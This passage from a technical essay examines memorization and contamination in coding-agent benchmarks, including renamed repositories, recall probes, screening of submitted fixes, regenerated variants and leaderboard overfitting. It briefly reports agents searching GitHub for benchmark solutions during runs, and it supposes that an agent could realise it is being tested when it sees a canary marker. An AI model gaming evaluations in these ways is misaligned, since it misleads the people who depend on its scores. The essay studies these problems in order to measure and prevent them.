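IR = geometric mean over tasks of (uses of old names + 1) ÷ (uses of new names + 1)

A value of 1 means no preference. The geometric mean stops one long run from dominating the result. The researchers ran each test twice, once with the old names listed first and once with them listed second, to cancel any effect of order.

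In SciWorld, training raised IR from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. These increases are consistent with the score drops and the repeated use of old names, so SciWorld is the study's strongest case.

The results on AgentBench's WebShop are much less clear. The two larger AgentLM models had IR values of 1.00 and 0.93, so they showed no preference for the names whose removal reduced their scores to almost nothing. Something else probably contributed to the drop, perhaps a general inability to handle prompts that differ from the training prompt. A value near 1 could also mean that the agent made few calls of either kind.

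General rigidity might also explain some of the AgentGym results. After training, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 100 to 32 on both Wordle and a maze game, even with the original names, so training damaged some of its abilities. A useful check would be to reword a part of the prompt unrelated to action names. If trained models did equally badly after that change, the names wouldn't be the problem.

The researchers suggest that models memorize names when they must learn many actions from few examples. SciWorld, with 26 renamed commands, and TextCraft, with three, fit this explanation. But AgentBench's WebShop has only two and produced the largest drops.

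The amount of training also matters. Over eight passes of training on the AgentBench runs, Qwen3-8B's database score with the original names rose early on, while its score with new names fell and later recovered. A developer who watched only the score with the original names could have picked a version that depended heavily on them.

### Asking for the file without showing the repository

A variant can reveal memorization only if the change interferes with what the model remembers. Other tests look for remembered material directly.

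Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the repository's name, but no files, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Since knowing a project well can be enough to guess the file, the researchers compared several sets of tasks:

| Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models | Average, reports without file paths or imports |
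|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same repositories | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular repositories | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The averages come from the values in the study's charts. Its text gives a higher range for the newer issues, 50% to 68% rather than the charts' 43% to 59%, which would narrow the gap to SWE-bench Verified.

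The most informative comparison is between old and newer issues in the same repositories, where models did 17 points better on the old ones on average. General knowledge of those repositories should help with both, so the gap suggests that models remember particular tasks. Another possible explanation is that the newer issues are harder to locate. The clearer reports in SWE-bench Verified probably don't explain much of the gap, since models did nearly as well on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified.

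Liang and colleagues also conclude that models are biased towards SWE-bench's repositories. If the charts are right, the evidence is weak, because models did no better on newer issues from those repositories than on issues from projects such as NumPy and pandas. The models may know all of these popular projects about equally well.

In another test, the researchers removed the functions that the reference repair changes and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured the share of the model's five-token sequences that also appeared in the repaired function. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other repositories.

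Much of a repaired function is usually old code, so a match may show that the model remembers the repository and not the repair. To check this, the researchers subtracted the output's overlap with the faulty version from its overlap with the repaired version. The Claude models' output was slightly closer to the repaired version on SWE-bench Verified, but most models' output was closer to the faulty version on the newer issues. We would expect this pattern if models had seen the older repairs but not the newer ones.

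A final test gave models only the lines before a change. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell how often a model would correctly guess a short passage in code it had never seen.

All three tests can detect knowledge that an agent has but doesn't need. If an agent remembers the right file but could also have found it in two searches, its score won't drop on a variant. The results therefore don't measure how much memory raised the score.

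### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons for dropping the benchmark. Reviewers audited 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions.

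Such faults can expose memorization by accident. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

A renamed repository would probably not reveal this case, because SchrodingerRepo takes its list of names from the repository before the repair, when `edit_only` doesn't exist yet. The model could write `edit_only` from memory and still pass. It may have learned the name from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but the unfair advantage would be the same.

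OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, trying to elicit details they should not be able to produce. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint.

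GPT-5 had the reference repair while it asked its questions, so it could have leaked the answer. Another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. This method finds memorized details that an ordinary run might never reveal, but OpenAI published only examples and gave no rate for each model. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete repair.

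### Screening the solutions that agents submit

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench scores but screened them for memorization. For Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude-based auditor estimated the probability that each submitted repair came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. If the auditor flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. At the main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

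Anthropic stated in a footnote that Claude Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held without the flagged tasks. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic still published a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without naming those tasks or reporting the score with them excluded. The complaint is fair, because a lead over an earlier Claude model can remain after the flagged tasks are removed even if both models' scores are inflated. Readers comparing Claude with another company's model need the score without the flagged tasks.

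Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, used a simpler check on their own benchmark, which includes tasks in reorganizing code and writing tests. They took each solution that passed and compared its added lines with those of the reference solution, using the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = lines in both solutions ÷ lines in either solution

| Type of task | Agent | Average similarity |
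|---|---|---|
| Reorganizing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Reorganizing code | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 |
| Writing tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Writing tests | GPT-5.4 | 0.08 |

The researchers found no clear evidence of memorization, since copied solutions would have a similarity close to 1. They interpret the figures for reorganized code to mean that the solutions share a third to a half of their lines, but this understates the overlap. If both solutions add the same number of lines, a similarity of 0.35 means that they share about 52% of them, and 0.51 means about 68%.

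Even 68% similarity may arise without memorization, because reorganizing code often means moving existing lines, and many of the tasks specify the interface that the new code must have. The comparison lacks a baseline, such as the similarity between the reference and solutions by programmers who had never seen it. An average can also hide a few exact copies among many original solutions. The low figures for test-writing tasks are more reassuring.

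Raghavendra and colleagues also checked whether agents had looked up solutions online. Two agents had searched GitHub's raw files in a total of four runs, all of which failed. A log of the agent's actions can distinguish a solution found online from one recalled from training, which a variant can't do because new names may interfere with both searching and recall.

Screening submitted code for copied text can flag individual tasks, and it works on ordinary runs of the original benchmark. But an agent that remembers the idea behind a fix and writes its own code for it will usually pass.

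### Which change exposes which kind of memory

"Memorization" covers at least three things in these studies, and no single change tests for all of them.

| What the model has learned | Change most likely to expose it | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The solution to a particular task | New values or rules that make the old answer wrong | Newer tasks from the same repository or site |
| How a particular repository is organized | New names for files, classes and functions | Tasks from repositories the model has not seen |
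| Habits tied to an interface | New action names, with the old ones rejected | The same model before it trained on that interface |

Renaming a repository is a poor way to detect recalled solutions, because a remembered repair still works under new names. Renaming mainly makes the code that needs fixing harder to find, which probably explains why it had almost no effect on Evolve-CTF's short puzzles.

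Knowing how a repository is organized isn't cheating in itself. Developers also work faster in a project they know, and a company whose agent works on Django every day benefits from that familiarity. But familiarity makes the score a misleading predictor of how the agent will do on a private codebase.

Three groups of tasks would separate recalled solutions from knowledge of a repository. The researcher applies the same renaming to old tasks in well-known repositories, new tasks in those same repositories, and new tasks in repositories the model has never seen:

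- drop on old tasks − drop on new tasks in the same repositories = effect of having seen the tasks
- drop on new tasks in known repositories − drop on new tasks in unseen ones = effect of knowing the repository
- drop on new tasks in unseen repositories = added difficulty, odd names and wrapper faults

None of these studies ran all three groups with a renamed repository. Private repositories could supply the unseen code. The groups would need similar scores on the unmodified tasks, and each would need several hundred tasks to detect differences of a few points.

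## Regenerating variants each round to limit contamination and overfitting

Many benchmarks compare agents in rounds, for instance once a month. The organiser can generate new variants for each round by changing the generator's seed, which makes memorization less useful without having to measure it first. Chen and colleagues argue that a perturbed benchmark that never changes can end up in training data just as the original did, so their tool generates a new view of the repository for every run.

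### What a new seed changes

On a SWE-bench task, a new seed changes names, file paths and layout, but the bug, its repair and the hidden tests stay the same. SchrodingerRepo also keeps definitions in their original order if their dependencies allow no other. It prepares its name mappings in advance, so the number of different-looking repositories depends on how many mappings exist.

A Django login bug shows what a model could still use. When a login attempt had no username, Django's `authenticate` method queried the database anyway. The repair adds two lines that return early if the username or password is missing. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and part of its title, the model named the right file, class and method and reproduced the new condition exactly. Suppose a generator now renames the repository:

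| What the model remembers | Value after renaming |
|---|---|
| The file `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` | None, because the path is different |
| The class `ModelBackend` and its method `authenticate` | Little, because a search for them should find nothing |
| The unwanted query is the one that looks up the user | Still tells the agent what to search for |
| A missing username or password should end the login early | Still the correct repair |

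GPT-5.2 didn't remember the repair perfectly, though. It put the check before the line that looks for the username under a custom field, while the real repair puts it after. The remembered version would lock out users on sites that pass an email address in that field. An agent that reads the surrounding code could correct this mistake whatever the names are.

Templates can also change the correct answer. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) fills in new file paths, ports and usernames for each episode, and a simulator computes the matching solution. A memorized answer then fails, even though the tools and procedure stay the same. *TRACE* (2026) generates training environments for agents, and its instructions are stricter, requiring different seeds to produce meaningfully different scenarios, "not just parameter swaps".

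The most direct test of whether a new surface protects a score comes from question-answering benchmarks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, started with ten models that showed no sign of having seen the questions. They trained these models on five benchmarks and then tested them on versions rewritten in 20 ways, including synonyms, translations and new questions based on the old ones. They used two measures:

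fidelity = share of questions on which an untrained model gets the same result in the old and new versions

resistance = share of new questions on which the result is the same before and after training on the old ones

None of the 20 methods significantly increased resistance on all five benchmarks compared with leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both measures. Some may still help on particular benchmarks. A renamed repository may offer more protection than a reworded question, because the agent has to find the code before it can use what it remembers.

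### Repeated scoring inflates the top score

Contamination occurs when benchmark tasks appear in a model's training data. Even when no model has seen the tasks, the top score can be too high, because many agents take the same test and people focus on the winner, whose score may partly reflect luck. Keeping the tasks secret prevents contamination but not this kind of overfitting.

Suppose 100 agents all have a true success rate of 70% on a certain kind of task, and each attempts the same 500 tasks once. If their errors are independent, the standard error of each score is

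√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the expected top score is

70 + 2.51 × 2.05 ≈ 75.1%.

The winner scores five points above the average agent despite being no better. The effect is smaller in practice because agents tend to fail the same hard tasks. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected lead over the average would be about 3.6 points.

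The winner may have come first because its runs happened to go well, because this round's names and wording suited it, or because it is unusually good at these 500 bugs. Running it again on new variants of the same tasks removes the advantage it got from lucky runs and wording, but only new tasks remove the advantage it got from the choice of bugs.

Suppose these sources account for 10%, 20% and 70% of the variance. On average, the winner's 5.1 points of luck divide in the same proportions, into 0.5, 1.0 and 3.6 points. Its expected score falls to 73.6% with new variants of the same tasks and to 70% with 500 new tasks.

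These proportions are invented, but the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard gives some idea of how much variance comes from chance differences between runs. In February 2026, it ran each model five times on 57 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 tasks every time and 17 never, so its results varied on only six. We can estimate from these counts that chance accounted for 10% to 14% of the variance in its results. For DeepSeek-V3.2, whose results varied on 18 tasks, the share was roughly 27% to 40%. Much of the remaining variance arises because some tasks are harder than others for every agent, which doesn't favour any of them.

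A single developer can create the same problem by trying many prompts or scaffolds and keeping the best. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that developers often tune scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, and that reporting only an agent's best run overstates its ability. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the leaderboard gives a standard error of 2.76 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 points between single runs. The best of five runs would typically score about 7 points above the average.

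### A procedure for rounds

1. Draw a long random seed and keep it secret until the round ends. If the seed is a small number and the generator is public, a developer can produce every possible test in advance. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed beforehand lets the organiser prove later that nobody replaced it. The cost of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the variants during the round.
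2. Decide whether to publish the generator. If it is public, other researchers can find its faults and recreate past rounds, but developers can also make unlimited practice material. *EMemBench* (2026), which tests agents' memory of games, publishes its generator, settings and seeds instead of a fixed set of questions. A private generator is harder to train on, but outsiders have to trust the organiser.
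3. Run several variants of each task. This averages out luck with runs and wording, but it is expensive. SWE-rebench lists a cost of $1.12 per problem for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, three variants of 500 tasks would cost about $1,700 per agent, before the extra exploration that unfamiliar names cause.
4. Carry a small, secret set of variants from one round to the next. This links the rounds, but the set becomes less trustworthy each time an agent attempts it.
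5. Publish old variants after the organiser has retired their underlying tasks. Publishing them earlier allows faster scrutiny, but it exposes bugs that will appear again in later rounds.

Secrecy is only partial in any case, because an agent that runs on a company's model sends each task to that company's servers.

The fixed set of tasks carried over between rounds can show whether a new round is harder. If an unchanged agent scores 70% on one round's variants and 66% on the next, but stays at 70% on the fixed set, the new variants are probably harder. If a new model gains 6 points on the fixed set but only 2 on fresh variants, its developer may have trained on the fixed set or tuned the agent to it. With 100 fixed tasks, however, a score near 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so only large differences are informative.

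*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions for language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions in each update, so the whole set changes roughly every six months. Because most questions carry over, consecutive rounds are easy to compare, but a question may stay in use for months after its release. Updates also take regular work and computing time, and the organisers limit the leaderboard to 40 to 50 models to keep this manageable.

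### Training on old variants or on the generator

Training on published variants can raise a model's scores on later ones, even if no text matches. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, training on reworded copies raised accuracy by 2 points on the exercises that had been reworded and by 7 points on the rest.

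These gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests the model had learned the style of the test. This evidence is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark from the start. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that answered single questions, so the effect on agents could be quite different.

Developers who want to keep such copies out of their training data may fail to find them. Spiesberger and colleagues applied standard filters to reworded copies they had found in Olmo 3's training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Many of these filters look for matching text, so a renamed repository would probably get past them too, and even a careful developer could train on a variant by accident.

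OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find and exclude benchmark files. The organiser should add the marker only when releasing a variant, because an agent that sees it during a test may realise it is being tested.

A developer can also deliberately train on variants from a public generator. This teaches robustness if the model improves on changes that the generator doesn't make. For example, training on randomized variants closed about 27% of the gap on runtime errors that Zhou and colleagues had left out of training. TimeWarp's models also improved on an unseen site design after training on five others.

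If the gain appears only on new seeds from the same generator, the model has probably learned the generator's patterns. For example, if the generator often replaces "Query" with "Ledger", the model could learn to reverse the substitution and recognize the original repository. Training on thousands of renamed copies of the same 500 tasks could also teach the model the 500 repairs, so the training and test tasks must differ.

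Models can also learn to depend on whatever is kept fixed. *TRACE* generates new database records and requests but copies the exact tool names and parameters of the benchmark it targets. A model trained this way can't memorize the records, but it may rely on the tool names, as the models in the PIPE experiments did. Testing on new seeds, on a generator built by someone else and on new tasks would show how far the training generalizes.

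### Evidence from benchmarks that redraw tasks

The evidence that regeneration protects agent benchmarks is limited. ScrambleToolBench redraws its tasks for every episode, and Chen and colleagues used three seeds per task, but neither compares successive rounds as new models appear. No published study seems to have followed the same agents through several rounds of regenerated variants and measured whether contamination or overfitting declined. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) still describes random file names, layouts and data values for OSWorld as something future benchmarks will probably use.

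*DAEDALUS* (2026) uses an agent to write new tasks for an existing environment. Nine models attempted 81 such tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, and their ranking was consistent with the ranking on AppWorld's own test set. The new tasks change the goal as well as surface details. However, the method relies on a language model as judge, which the researchers acknowledge is imperfect. A similar ranking also doesn't show that the scores are free of contamination.

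### Collecting new tasks instead

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live take new bugs from GitHub. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests, filtered them to 153,400 candidates, and used automated installation and testing to get 21,336 usable tasks. The SWE-rebench leaderboard runs every model with the same simple scaffold and marks results on tasks older than the model as potentially contaminated.

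*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which uses an agent to set up each repository as it was just before the repair. Old code often breaks with newer libraries, so the agent can install only versions that existed at the time. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. A month later, the benchmark had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories (SWE-bench-Live, 2025).

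The agent framework OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live under the same settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overfitting to SWE-bench may explain the gap. But developers had screened the Verified tasks for clear reports and fair tests, so part of the gap must exist because those tasks are easier or better.

The researchers also compared repositories within SWE-bench-Live. The agent solved 22.96% of 216 tasks from repositories that SWE-bench uses and 18.89% of 1,103 tasks from other repositories, even though the other repositories were smaller on average. This fits the idea that the agent benefits from familiar repositories, but the 4.1-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 10 points.

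New tasks may still have appeared in a model's training data. Most of these tasks are older than the Claude model, since they go back to January 2024 and the model dates from February 2025. Its success rate was fairly stable across the quarters, so there is no clear sign that exposure helped it on the older tasks.

The main weakness of collecting new tasks is that a round can yield too few of them. SWE-rebench's February 2026 round had only 57 tasks. Its published error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6 covers variation between runs, but the choice of tasks adds about 6 points of uncertainty. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the organisers have since moved to larger batches, with 110 tasks for March, April and part of May.

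Rounds of new tasks are also hard to compare. Between January and February, Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5% and overtook Kimi K2 Thinking, which rose from 43.8% to 57.4%. The tasks changed, but the organisers also dropped worked examples from the prompt, removed an 80-step limit and supplied the names of functions that some tests call. We can't separate these effects without a rerun of January's tasks under the new rules. Of the 97 entries on the leaderboard, 63 have no February score.

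Collecting tasks automatically also introduces new faults. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a task's tests are fair, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. SWE-bench Pro also draws its tasks from repositories, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it.

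| | New variants of old tasks | Newly collected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many versions of a fixed set of bugs | Often about 50 to 110 per round on SWE-rebench |
| Comparing rounds | Easier, because the bugs are the same | Harder, because difficulty changes too |
| Remembered repairs | Still useful | No help if the task is newer than the model |
| Familiar repositories | Less useful after renaming | Still useful if the repository is old |
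| Luck with particular tasks | Remains | Disappears |
| Faulty tasks | The same ones return until someone fixes them | Each round brings new ones |

Regeneration also can't restore difficulty for the strongest agents unless the changes make the tasks harder. The evaluation company Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified as of September 2026, meaning it failed only 15 tasks. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 tasks, so Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the faulty tasks. It may have guessed some unstated requirements, but memory is another likely explanation, and much of that memory would still help on a renamed version.

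An organiser can combine the methods by collecting new tasks and renaming their repositories, as Chen and colleagues did with 110 SWE-rebench tasks. Memorised fixes won't work on the new bugs, and renaming makes familiarity with an old repository less helpful. After each round, the organiser can publish that round's tasks without exposing those in the next. Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks, already offers 860 past SWE-rebench tasks in monthly sets.
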